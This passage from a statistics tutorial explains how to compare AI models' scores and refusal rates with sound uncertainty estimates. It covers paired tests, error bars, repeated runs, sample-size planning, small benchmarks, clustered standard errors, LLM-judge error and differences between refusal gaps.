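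|d| ≤ D ≤ the smaller of p_A + p_B and 2 − p_A − p_B

For refusal rates of 12% and 9% on 500 shared prompts, the possibilities are as follows.

| Prompts both models refused | Prompts they disagreed on | SE (points) | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 0.76 | 3.93 | below 0.001 |
| 35 | 35 | 1.18 | 2.55 | 0.011 |
| 23 | 59 | 1.53 | 1.96 | 0.05 |
| 5 (about what chance would give) | 95 | 1.94 | 1.54 | 0.12 |
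| 0 | 105 | 2.04 | 1.47 | 0.14 |

So the published rates are compatible with anything from very strong evidence of a difference to hardly any. The difference is significant if A also refused at least 23 of the 45 prompts that B refused. That much overlap seems likely for two models with similar safety training, but a reader cannot confirm it from the rates.

Sometimes the two models' totals are enough to determine whether the difference between them is significant. If A had refused 66 prompts and B 45, the paired z-score would exceed 1.96 whatever the overlap. A lead of five items or fewer is never significant at the 5% level on the exact McNemar test, however large the evaluation. Even if the models disagreed on only five items and all five went the same way, p would be 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.063, and any further disagreements would raise it. A model that solves three more problems than another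 on one run of a benchmark therefore has no significant lead.

Between these limits, Wang offers a rule of thumb based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. The SE of a paired difference is usually close to the ordinary SE of one model's score. In the refusal example, using A's SE of 1.45 points gives a z-score of 2.07 and a p-value of about 0.04. Wang tested the rule only on evaluations that mark answers right or wrong, so its accuracy for refusals is unknown. It also fails on multiple-choice tests when models score near the level of guessing, because the SE of the difference is then closer to what the unpaired formula gives. Evaluators can avoid this guesswork by publishing the item-level results, or at least the number of disagreements in each direction.

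### Reading error bars on a chart

Charts of model scores usually show a separate error bar for each model, and readers compare the bars by eye. The 95% intervals for A and B overlap from 9.2% to 11.5%, even though the paired difference is significant.

Two scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap and the samples are independent. Suppose both scores have the same SE and their intervals just touch. The scores are then 2 × 1.96, or 3.92, SEs apart, but the SE of the difference is only √2 times the SE of each score, so z is 2.77 and p is about 0.006. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs*, a paper on error bars in psychology, gives the rule that two independent means differ significantly when they are about three SEs apart. At that distance, the 95% intervals still overlap by almost one SE.

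If two models' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, the difference between their scores is significant at the 5% level, as *Measuring Coverage in MNCH* notes for health surveys. The difference can also be significant when the intervals overlap. The non-overlap rule holds for paired data too, because the standard error of a difference cannot exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors.

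Bars that extend one SE on either side of the score cause the opposite mistake, because a visible gap between them doesn't prove that the difference is significant. The bars just touch when two scores are 2 SEs apart, which for independent samples means a z-score of 1.41 and a p-value of 0.16. In the refusal example, A's bar would run from 10.5% to 13.5% and B's from 7.7% to 10.3%. These bars don't overlap, but p would be 0.12 if the models had been given separate prompts.

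Arawjo (2026) reports in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when AI companies plot error bars at all, they mostly plot one standard error, often without a label. Each bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, but readers tend to treat it as nearly certain to contain it. Arawjo wants companies to plot labelled 95% intervals. That would correct the overconfidence about each score, but readers would still miss real differences between scores.

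Some researchers choose the length of error bars so that readers can judge significance by whether the bars overlap. *Rate adaptive pacing in people with chronic heart failure*, a medical review, used 84% intervals because two of these just touch when p is about 0.05. This works for independent results with similar SEs, but the paired refusal data would need intervals of about 60%, and another pair of models would need a different length. Wang makes a similar point about leaderboards, where two versions of one model may agree on almost every question while both differ greatly from a third model, so one error bar per model cannot be right for every pair. A chart meant to compare two models should show the difference between them, with its own interval.

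### What repeated answers add

Pairing reduces data noise because both models answer the same questions, but it doesn't reduce prediction noise, which is the randomness in each model's answers. If model A happens to refuse a prompt on one run, that doesn't make model B any more or less likely to refuse it. Prediction noise therefore makes up a larger share of the total noise after pairing, so asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the total by a larger proportion.

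Suppose again that a quarter of the variance of a single answer in the refusal example is prediction noise. In the unpaired comparison, the variance per prompt is 0.1875, of which 0.047 is prediction noise. Pairing lowers the total to 0.069 but leaves the prediction noise unchanged, so it now accounts for about two thirds of the variance. With five answers per prompt from each model, the unpaired SE would fall only from 1.94 to 1.73 points, while the paired SE would fall from 1.18 to 0.79. Repeated runs can therefore add little precision to a single score, as Zhou's team found, and still make a paired comparison considerably more precise.

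A model's verdicts on the same questions can change surprisingly often between runs. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* reports that Anthropic's model Opus 5, given the same 18 flawed problems twice, rejected 9 on the first run and 8 on the second, but reached the same verdict on only 11. It switched from rejecting to not rejecting on four problems, and the other way on three. Any comparison of two models that uses one answer per question includes this kind of variation from both models.

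Wang measured the two kinds of noise across many benchmarks and found that, in paired comparisons, prediction noise is typically the larger. HumanEval has 164 questions, and for two typical models that each answer about half of them correctly, Wang gives these approximate figures:

| Analysis | SE of the difference (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 |
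| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Averaging can help more when the two models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The paired z-score was 1.7 with one answer per problem and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (saved stages of the training). The SE from data noise was about a sixth of the SE from prediction noise, so averaging 36 answers per problem would cut the total SE to about a quarter of its single-answer value.

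The evaluator averages each model's scores on a question, subtracts one average from the other, and puts the n differences into the paired formula. Separating data noise from prediction noise is harder, because an average over a few answers still contains some prediction noise. Wang estimated the paired data noise on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from five answers per question. The estimate had a typical error of about 70% until a correction removed the remaining prediction noise.

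Averaging also means that the evaluator compares the models' expected scores on a single try. Wang gives the example of a model that has a 10% chance of solving every problem and another that always solves half of them and never the rest. The second has the higher expected score, 50% against 10%. But if users can try many times and check the answers, the first model eventually solves every problem, while the second still solves only half. Similarly, a persistent attacker may get more from a model that has a small chance of complying with each harmful request than from one that always complies with half of them and never with the rest.

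Repeated runs, like a large number of questions, can make a very small difference statistically significant. In another of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and the other has a 61% chance. With enough runs, the second model's advantage will be significant.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Miller's formula for the number of questions combines pairing with repetition. To detect a true difference δ with one test at the 5% level and 80% power, an evaluation needs

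n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

independent questions. Here ω² is the variance, from question to question, of the true difference between the models, or Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B). The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the prediction noise of a single answer, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. An evaluator can estimate all of these from earlier results. With one answer each, the bracket is simply D − d².

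Miller's worked example assumes no prediction noise, an ω² of 1/9 and a difference of 3 points to detect. The formula then gives 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. However, he derives the 1/9 incorrectly. He assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the correlation between the models is 0.5, which gives an ω² of 1/12 and requires only 727 questions. The figure of 969 requires a correlation of one third. Aiming for about 1,000 questions is still sensible for differences of this size, since few evaluations are free of prediction noise.

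For the refusal example, the bracketed term is 0.069 and the formula gives about 600 shared prompts. Separate sets would need more than 1,600 prompts per model. If the true rates and overlap matched the invented counts, a test on the 500 shared prompts would detect the difference about 72% of the time, compared with 34% for separate sets. However, D has to be guessed in advance. If the models disagreed on 12% of the prompts instead of 7%, the number of shared prompts needed would rise to about 1,040.

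Miller also uses the formula to show that collecting more answers per question reduces the smallest difference that a fixed number of questions can reliably detect. With 198 questions and substantial prediction noise, going from one answer per question to ten reduces this difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

### Small evaluations

The formulas so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Many newer benchmarks have only a few dozen expensive tasks, which can be too few for this approximation to hold. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and known true scores, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. The usual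 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

The failure is plainest near 0% and 100%. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the estimated SE is zero and the interval has no width at all. If it answers 18 correctly, the interval runs from 77% to 103%. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is

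[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. It pulls the centre towards 50% and always stays between 0% and 100%. For 18 out of 20, it runs from 70% to 97%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every true score as equally likely, then updates on the results. After S successes in n questions, the true score follows a Beta(S + 1, n − S + 1) distribution, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. In this case it is almost identical to Wilson's.

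They recommend comparing two models tested on separate questions by drawing many values from each model's Beta distribution, subtracting them in pairs, and taking the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. For shared questions, their method also includes the correlation between the models. A program draws 10,000 combinations of two true scores and a correlation, weights each combination by how well it predicts the observed table of agreements and disagreements, and calculates the interval from the weighted score differences. They consider ignoring the pairing a reasonable and easier alternative, though it produces wider intervals.

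The main simulations drew the true scores from the same even distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which could favour that method. Bowyer's team reran them with models that were mostly strong or mostly weak, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. The team gives no exact minimum number of questions for using the usual formula safely, because it depends on the data. Wang is content to use the formula with more than about 100 questions. The shortfall is modest at that size, and both Wang and Bowyer's team would agree that 20 questions are too few.

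An example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) shows how much the choice of test can matter at that size. Of the 20 problems that two methods attempted, both solved 7, only the new method solved 8, only the old one solved 1, and neither solved 4, so the new method leads by 35 percentage points. The paired z-score is 2.73, which gives a p-value of 0.006. The p-value is 0.020 with the z-version of McNemar's test, 0.021 with the mid-p test and 0.039 with the exact test. All four are below 0.05, but the paired z-score makes the evidence look far stronger than nine disagreements justify. If only the new method had solved 7 problems instead of 8, the exact p-value would have been 0.07.

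## When test questions are not independent

The formulas for a single score, an unpaired difference and a paired difference all assume that the evaluator drew each item independently. Many evaluations instead contain clusters, which are sets of related items, such as several questions about one passage in a reading test or six wordings of one request in a safety test. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of the questions about it wrong, so the third question adds less information than the first. Ignoring this usually makes the standard error of a single score too small. In a comparison of subgroups, it can make the standard error too small or too large, depending on whether each cluster lies inside one subgroup or spans both.

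### Recognising clusters

One way to find clusters is to imagine collecting a new sample of items. Items that would be included or left out together belong to the same cluster.

| Cluster | What its items share | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on one passage | The text and its difficulties | The same passage appears in several items |
| Translations of one question | The underlying problem | The number of items is a multiple of the number of languages |
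| Paraphrases of one prompt | The request | The wording differs but the desired response is the same |
| One template filled with many group names | Everything except the name | The items become identical once the names are blanked out |
| Repeated answers to one question | The whole prompt | There are more marks than distinct prompts |
| Agent runs in one scenario | The task, files and tools | All runs start from the same environment |

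A benchmark can contain far fewer independent questions than its size suggests. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated the 6,690 multiple-choice questions in *DiagnosticIQ*, a benchmark on industrial maintenance, from 118 expert-written rules. They estimate that the effective sample size is only about 130. For a model that answers three quarters of the questions correctly, the 95% interval would be about ±1 percentage point with 6,690 independent questions, but more than ±7 points with 130. The three best models scored within one point of each other, and rule-level tests could not distinguish them.

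Safety tests often have a similar structure: *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that their prompts tend to come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases. It also discusses a published disclosure in which 4 of 328 prompts were flagged. Treating prompts as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of affected prompts. Users receive responses, but the share of affected responses can't be calculated from the disclosure. For one flagged prompt, the problem appeared in about half of the sampled responses, so responses to the same prompt were clearly correlated.

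### The clustered standard error

Miller recommends a formula from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. The evaluator subtracts the overall score s̄ from every mark, adds up these deviations within each cluster, and squares each cluster's total:

SE_clustered = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ]

Here s_ic is the score on item i in cluster c, and n is the total number of items. When scores within a cluster are uncorrelated, positive and negative deviations partly cancel, and the clustered SE is close to the ordinary ("naive") SE. When the scores are positively correlated, the deviations add up before they are squared, which makes the clustered SE larger.

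Suppose a test has four passages with three questions each. A model answers every question right on two passages and every question wrong on the other two, so it scores 50%. Each of the 12 marks deviates from the average by +0.5 or −0.5. The naive SE is √[(12 × 0.25/11)/12], or 0.15. For the clustered SE, the deviations are first added up within each passage, which gives totals of +1.5 or −1.5. The squares of the four totals sum to 9, so the clustered SE is (√9)/12, or 0.25. This equals √(0.5 × 0.5/4), the SE for four independent observations, because the result on one question about a passage determines the results on the other two.

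### The design effect

A shorter formula is more convenient for planning an evaluation or judging one from its description. It uses the intraclass correlation r, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If one mark has variance v, two marks from the same cluster have covariance r × v. The total of m marks in a cluster contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is

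m × v + m(m − 1) × r × v = m × v × [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the marks were independent, the variance would be m × v. The factor in brackets, called the design effect, multiplies the variance of the score, and its square root multiplies the SE. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would be equally informative. In the example with four passages, r is 1 and m is 3, so the design effect is 3 and the 12 questions are only as informative as 4 independent ones.

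Less extreme correlations also reduce the effective sample size. With 30 questions in six paraphrases each and an r of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.5, or 3.5, so the 180 prompts are equivalent to about 51 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses this layout in two of the test batteries with which it looks for changes in models' behaviour, and treats the question as the independent unit. More paraphrases would hardly help, because as m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters divided by r, which is 60 here. An evaluator who runs an agent thousands of times in five scenarios, with an r of 0.5, never has more than the equivalent of 10 independent runs.

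The same rule applies to repeated answers to one question, where r is the share of the variance that is data noise. For *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) sent 120 prompts to four models five times each and recorded whether each answer named an individual professional, such as an estate agent. He works at a company that studies how AI systems recommend businesses and people. The intraclass correlation within prompts was 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent answers.

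For clusters of unequal size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* recommends the average cluster size as a reasonable approximation for m. This fails when a few clusters are very large. The correct value is the cluster size averaged over items rather than clusters, or Σm_c²/n, where m_c is the size of cluster c. If one passage has 50 questions and ten others have one each, the average passage has 5.5 questions, but the correct m is about 42. The clustered SE formula handles unequal sizes without adjustment.

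Clustering also multiplies the required sample size by the design effect. Detecting the 3-point difference between models A and B took about 600 independent shared prompts. If the evaluator writes each question in six wordings, and the intraclass correlation of the differences between the models is 0.1, the design effect is 1.5. The test then requires about 900 prompts, made from about 150 questions. An evaluator who estimates these quantities from part of an earlier evaluation should draw whole clusters, as Miller advises, because drawing individual prompts would split them up.

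### How much clustering changes real scores

Miller measured the effect for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column gives the effective sample size, calculated from the ratio.

| | Questions | Clusters | Naive SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Effective sample size |
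|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

If every cluster were of average size, these ratios would imply intraclass correlations of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. DROP and RACE-H are both reading tests, so the kind of cluster alone doesn't determine how much clustering matters. Miller concludes that the intervals for reading tests in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow, and suggests that evaluators publish the number of clusters along with the number of questions.

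Clustering sometimes makes no difference. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, users write their own prompts and rarely repeat one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compared the variance with and without allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt, and found a median ratio of 1.000.

Miller's ratios apply to single scores. Multiplying the SE of a paired difference by 3.05 because the test is DROP would be a mistake. Pairing already removes the difficulty that a passage has for both models, so what matters for the comparison is whether one model's advantage varies from passage to passage. The evaluator therefore has to put the differences d_ic, model A's mark minus model B's on each item, into the clustered formula:

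SE_paired, clustered = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d) )² ]

Combining two models' clustered standard errors with the correlation between their scores on individual questions can give the wrong standard error for the difference between the models. The correct correlation is between their total scores on each cluster, which can differ from the question-level correlation.

Clustering in the differences can range from negligible to severe, depending on the pair of models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined nine pairs of neighbouring models near the top of the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The test's 14 subjects served as clusters of about 859 questions each. The median intraclass correlation of the differences was 0.001, but the clusters were so large that the median design effect was still 1.88. For one pair, the correlation was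 0.036 and the design effect 31.5, because specific subjects accounted for most of the gap between the two models. These estimates are rough because there were only 14 clusters.

The effective sample size of a dataset therefore depends on what is being estimated. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives another example, in which the same 1,000 rows from an experiment on documents were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

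### Clusters inside a subgroup and clusters that span both

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model refuses prompts about some group more often than neutral prompts. Each subgroup has N prompts, each mark has variance v, and the prompts come from templates. If all the prompts were independent, the variance of the gap would be the sum of two equal parts:

independent prompts: Var(gap) = 2v / N

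One way to build the test is to write one set of templates for the group and another for the neutral prompts. Every template then lies wholly inside one subgroup, an arrangement that statisticians call nested. With m prompts per template, the design effect multiplies the variance of each refusal rate. The two rates share no templates, so their variances still add:

nested templates: Var(gap) = (2v / N) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

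The naive SE is now too small. If one neutral template happens to sound alarming, all m prompts made from it raise the neutral refusal rate without a matching increase in the other rate.

The evaluator could instead fill every template twice, once with the group's name and once with a neutral term. Each template then spans both subgroups. If it sounds alarming, it raises both refusal rates, and most of the effect disappears in the subtraction. For a single pair of prompts, the variance of the difference is v + v − 2rv, and averaging over N pairs gives

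spanning templates, one pair each: Var(gap) = (2v / N) × (1 − r)

The naive SE is now too large, for the same reason that the unpaired formula overestimates the SE when two models answer the same questions. To get the smaller SE that the design allows, the evaluator has to subtract scores within each template and calculate the SE from those differences.

Tests often combine the two features, with several wordings of each template in both subgroups. There are then two correlations to consider. Let r_w be the correlation between two prompts in the same template and the same subgroup, and r_b the correlation between two prompts in the same template but different subgroups. Each template has m prompts per subgroup. Adding up all the variances and covariances gives

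Var(gap) = (2v / N) × [1 + (m − 1)r_w − m × r_b]

In a nested design, r_b is zero and the formula reduces to the usual design effect. If the gap is the same on every template, r_b equals r_w and the factor becomes 1 − r. If the gap varies between templates, r_b is smaller than r_w and pairing loses part of its advantage.

In the earlier example with 400 prompts about a group and 400 neutral ones, model A's gap was 5 points. Suppose those prompts had instead come from templates with five wordings each, and r_w = 0.3.

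| Design | Templates | Variance compared with independent prompts | SE (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts | none | 1 | 2.3 | 0.03 |
| Different templates for each subgroup | 160 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 0.15 |
| Same templates, same gap on each (r_b = 0.3) | 80 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| Same templates, varying gap (r_b = 0.15) | 80 | 1.45 | 2.8 | 0.08 |

The refusal rates are identical in all four rows, but the evidence for a gap ranges from fairly strong to weak. In the last row, the true gap varies between templates with a standard deviation of about 18 points. Shared templates are still better than separate ones there, but the naive SE is too small even though every template spans both subgroups. An evaluator can reduce this risk by writing more templates and using fewer wordings of each. With a single pair per template, the term in r_w disappears and the factor is 1 − r_b, which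 is below 1 whenever r_b is positive.

In practice the evaluator doesn't need to know either correlation. It is enough to calculate one gap per template, by averaging over its wordings in each subgroup and subtracting, and then to treat the templates' gaps as a single sample. Their spread reflects both the chance in individual answers and any real variation between templates. (If the templates differ in size, the clustered formula gives each its proper weight.)

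In Żatuchin's study, nine prompts existed in both English and a local language, with 180 answers in each. The models named an individual in 36.7% of the English answers and 15.6% of the local-language answers. If all 360 answers were independent, that difference would have a z-score of 4.7 and a p-value of about 0.000003. After Żatuchin corrected for clustering, the p-value was 0.074. He considers the direction clear but the study too small to settle the matter.

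Researchers who estimate an intraclass correlation for a comparison should estimate it within each subgroup, because pooling the data makes a real difference between subgroups look like similarity within clusters. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes an example with repeated verdicts on correct and incorrect responses. Two of the models seemed to have much higher correlations than the rest when the two kinds of response were pooled, but this difference disappeared when the correlations were calculated separately for each kind.

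One test can also contain both kinds of cluster. If a test uses ten first names for each of two groups and puts every name into every template, each template spans both groups but each name belongs to only one. A name that a model associates with a particular celebrity affects its group's rate in every template, so averaging out the effect requires more names rather than more templates.

### Which level to cluster at

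Prompts usually belong to several possible clusters at once, such as a template, a topic, a language and the person who wrote them. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) argues that the right level of clustering depends on how the researcher sampled the units and how the units were assigned to conditions. It holds that correlation within clusters is neither sufficient nor necessary to justify clustering, and it rejects the seemingly safe rules of clustering at every level where results are correlated or at the broadest level available.

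For example, an evaluator might draw 500 prompts at random from a log of millions. Prompts about medicine will resemble each other, but because the evaluator drew each prompt separately, the mix of topics would vary randomly from sample to sample. The ordinary SE already covers that variation, and clustering by topic would make the interval too wide. If the evaluator had drawn 50 users at random and taken ten prompts from each, the users would be the clusters. Assignment to conditions can also create clusters. When whole classes of students receive AI help or go without it, the class is the cluster, even if the researcher selected every student individually.

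An earlier version of the paper, by Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), includes a simulation in which this choice changes the SE by a factor of 25. The population had 100 clusters, and a treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of them and lowered it by 1 in the other half. The average effect was therefore zero. The researchers drew about 100,000 units at random and assigned the treatment at random. The textbook correction multiplies the variance by

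1 + (correlation of outcomes) × (correlation of treatment) × (units per cluster)

where both correlations are within clusters. Both were about 0.001, so this factor was practically 1. The clustered SE was nevertheless 0.100, compared with 0.004 for the unclustered one, because the effect itself varied so much between clusters. The small SE was the correct one. All 100 clusters were in the sample, and a new random sample would include them all again.

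If those 100 clusters had been a sample from thousands, the large SE would have been correct, yet the data would have looked the same. The evaluator therefore has to decide what population the claim covers, much as when choosing between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. A comparison on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro shouldn't be clustered by subject if the claim is about those 14. Clustering is needed if the claim is about subjects in general, and the sample is then only 14 observations.

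Intermediate cases arise when the sample contains a large share of all the clusters that exist. Abadie and colleagues used US census data from every state to estimate how earnings differ between people with and without some college education. The SE was 0.0012 unclustered, 0.0269 clustered by state, and 0.0035 with their own method. In simulations based on the same data, the unclustered SE was less than a third of the correct size and the clustered SE was more than seven times the correct size. Their method needs many observations from both conditions in each cluster, which a set of templates with one pair each doesn't provide.

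Few sets of templates include nearly all the possible ones, so clustering by template is normally right for claims about new prompts. When clusters are nested, such as paraphrases within questions within templates, the evaluator should cluster at the highest level that was sampled. The formula then allows for any pattern of correlation within each of those clusters. A mixed model, a kind of regression with a separate variance for each source of variation, can handle several levels at once.

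### When there are only a few clusters

The clustered SE is itself an estimate, and it is less precise when there are few clusters. If the model in the four-passage example had still given six right answers, but split 2, 1, 2 and 1 across the passages, the clustered SE would be 0.08, about half the naive one. Four passages are too few to tell whether that smaller SE reflects the test or chance.

A partial remedy is to treat each cluster as one observation and replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the SE. With degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one, the multiplier is 2.05 for 30 clusters, 2.26 for 10 and 3.18 for 4. In the original example, the four passage scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their average has an SE of 0.29 when the variance is divided by 3 rather than 4. The 95% interval is therefore 50% plus or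 minus 92 points, compared with a naive interval of 20% to 80% for the same answers. An interval wider than the whole scale is unsatisfactory, but it is this wide because four all-or-nothing passages provide very little evidence.

The same change applies to planning. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which compared two ways of giving feedback to a coding model, calculates the smallest true difference that its tasks could detect with 80% power as

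(t_0.975 + t_0.80) × s / √C

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between the conditions, C is the number of tasks, and both t values have C − 1 degrees of freedom. For nine clusters, the bracket is 3.2 instead of the usual 2.8. The smallest detectable difference is thus about 14% larger than the ordinary formula would suggest.

The bootstrap is a common alternative. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that resamples whole clusters, so drawing a passage includes all of its questions. In a comparison of subgroups, each template's versions for both subgroups must be drawn together to preserve the pairs. This method works well with many clusters and handles unequal cluster sizes and complicated scores. With few clusters, its SE is too small by a factor of √[(C − 1)/C], where C is the number of clusters. The shortfall is about 5% for 10 clusters and 13% for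 4. In the four-passage example, the resampled score can take only five values (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%), and the middle 95% of resampled scores covers the whole scale.

A sign-flip test that respects clustering has to flip the sign of a template's entire gap at once. A comparison based on five templates can therefore never reach significance on this test, however many wordings or repeated runs each template has, just as five disagreements cannot on the exact McNemar test. Six templates can reach significance, but only if all six gaps have the same sign.

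No method helps when a subgroup consists of a single cluster. If all the Swahili prompts come from one template that isn't used for English, an analyst can't tell from the data whether a difference comes from the language or the template.

### Errors that every item shares

Usually all the items in an evaluation share one standing instruction, and often one LLM judge, a second model that marks the answers. If that judge is unusually strict about what counts as a refusal, every mark is affected. The whole evaluation is then a single cluster as far as the judge is concerned, and the clustered SE can't detect the problem because the data contain no second judge for comparison. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides the variance of a score among such sources. Without its interaction terms, the formula is

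Var(score) = V_items / N + V_wordings / W + V_judges / J

for N items, W wordings of the instruction and J judges. More items reduce only the first part. Suppose that scores vary from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one judge and the 1.45-point SE of model A's refusal rate, the total SE is √(1.45² + 3²), or 3.3 points. With a hundred times as many prompts it would still be 3.0 points, while the reported SE would fall to 0.15.

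Messing tested this on 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, and disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instruction accounted for less than 0.5% on its own. In this test and another on political ideology, naive SEs were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. (Kaplan cites the shortfall as 40% to 60%.) On data from Chatbot Arena, naive 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained the target value only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around one judge's result.

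These percentages don't carry over to evaluations in general. Three judges are few for estimating how much judges vary, and the correction assumes that the claim extends to judges and wordings outside the study. If the goal is to estimate the average of a fixed panel of judges, Messing's intervals are too wide and cover that average 99% to 100% of the time. The percentages also differ for tests with an answer key. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the wording of the instruction for less than 3%. The share due to wording depends on which wordings are included. Messing had excluded a fifth wording that didn't ask for a letter as the answer, so many responses were cut off. Marking those responses wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

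When an evaluation needs a judge, adding judges can be more efficient than adding repeated runs. On the AILuminate data, Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings would reduce the SE by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repetitions, still with three judges, would reduce the SE by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

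A comparison between two models is less vulnerable to judge errors if the judge makes the same errors on both. Suppose that model A's true pass rate is 65% and model B's is 63%. A judge that is equally inaccurate on both shrinks the 2-point difference but doesn't reverse it. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a judge that is 3 percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer from A than one from B. The observed difference becomes −0.25 points, so A appears slightly worse. By these figures, a judge with equal errors would have shown about +1.7 points, and the extra misses on A's good answers subtract 0.03 × 65%, or 1.95 points. More test items would make the result more precise without correcting it. Messing's analysis doesn't cover this kind of error, because it leaves out the interaction between the judge and the model under test.

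Running the same judge again won't expose the error either. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that repetition with a fixed instruction measures only the randomness in the judge's answers. In a pilot with 20 responses, two rounds of scoring gave identical results. This shows that the judge was consistent, but not that it would have given the same scores if its instruction had been phrased differently. The evaluator has to mark the same answers again with other judges and other phrasings, and calculate the difference between the models for each combination. If the difference stays at about 3 points, the choice of judge matters little for the comparison, even when the individual refusal rates change considerably.

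## Comparing refusal gaps between groups of people, languages and models

To claim that model A has a larger refusal gap than model B, whether between groups of people or between languages, an evaluator needs the difference of differences. For subgroups 1 and 0 it is

(p_A1 − p_A0) − (p_B1 − p_B0)

where p_A1 is A's refusal rate on the prompts of subgroup 1, and so on. The estimate is calculated the same way however the evaluator collected the prompts, but its SE depends on which of the four rates share prompts.

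### Three designs and their standard errors

If each of the four rates comes from its own independent prompts, the four variances add:

SE = √[ p_A1(1 − p_A1)/n_A1 + p_A0(1 − p_A0)/n_A0 + p_B1(1 − p_B1)/n_B1 + p_B0(1 − p_B0)/n_B0 ]

In the earlier invented evaluation (400 prompts per cell, with refusal rates of 15% and 10% for A and 13% and 10% for B), this gave an SE of 3.2 points for the 2-point difference between the gaps.

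Usually both models answer the same prompts. The evaluator can then subtract B's mark from A's on every prompt, which gives a difference d_i of −1, 0 or 1, and average these differences within each subgroup. Subtracting one average from the other gives the same difference of gaps as before, because the order of the subtractions doesn't matter. The SE becomes

SE = √[ Var(d in subgroup 1)/n_1 + Var(d in subgroup 0)/n_0 ]

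If the two models disagree on 40 of the 400 prompts about the group and on 32 of the 400 neutral ones, the SE falls to 2.1 points and the 95% interval runs from −2.2 to 6.2. The evaluation also requires writing half as many prompts.

In the third design the prompts also match across subgroups, as translations do, or templates that span both groups. Each matched pair then produces four marks, which combine into one number:

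h_i = (A's mark in subgroup 1 − A's mark in subgroup 0) − (B's mark in subgroup 1 − B's mark in subgroup 0)

Each value of h ranges from −2 to 2. The average of the n values is the difference of gaps, and its SE is √[Var(h)/n]. Var(h) already reflects every correlation among the four marks, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate the correlations separately.

### The same test as a regression term

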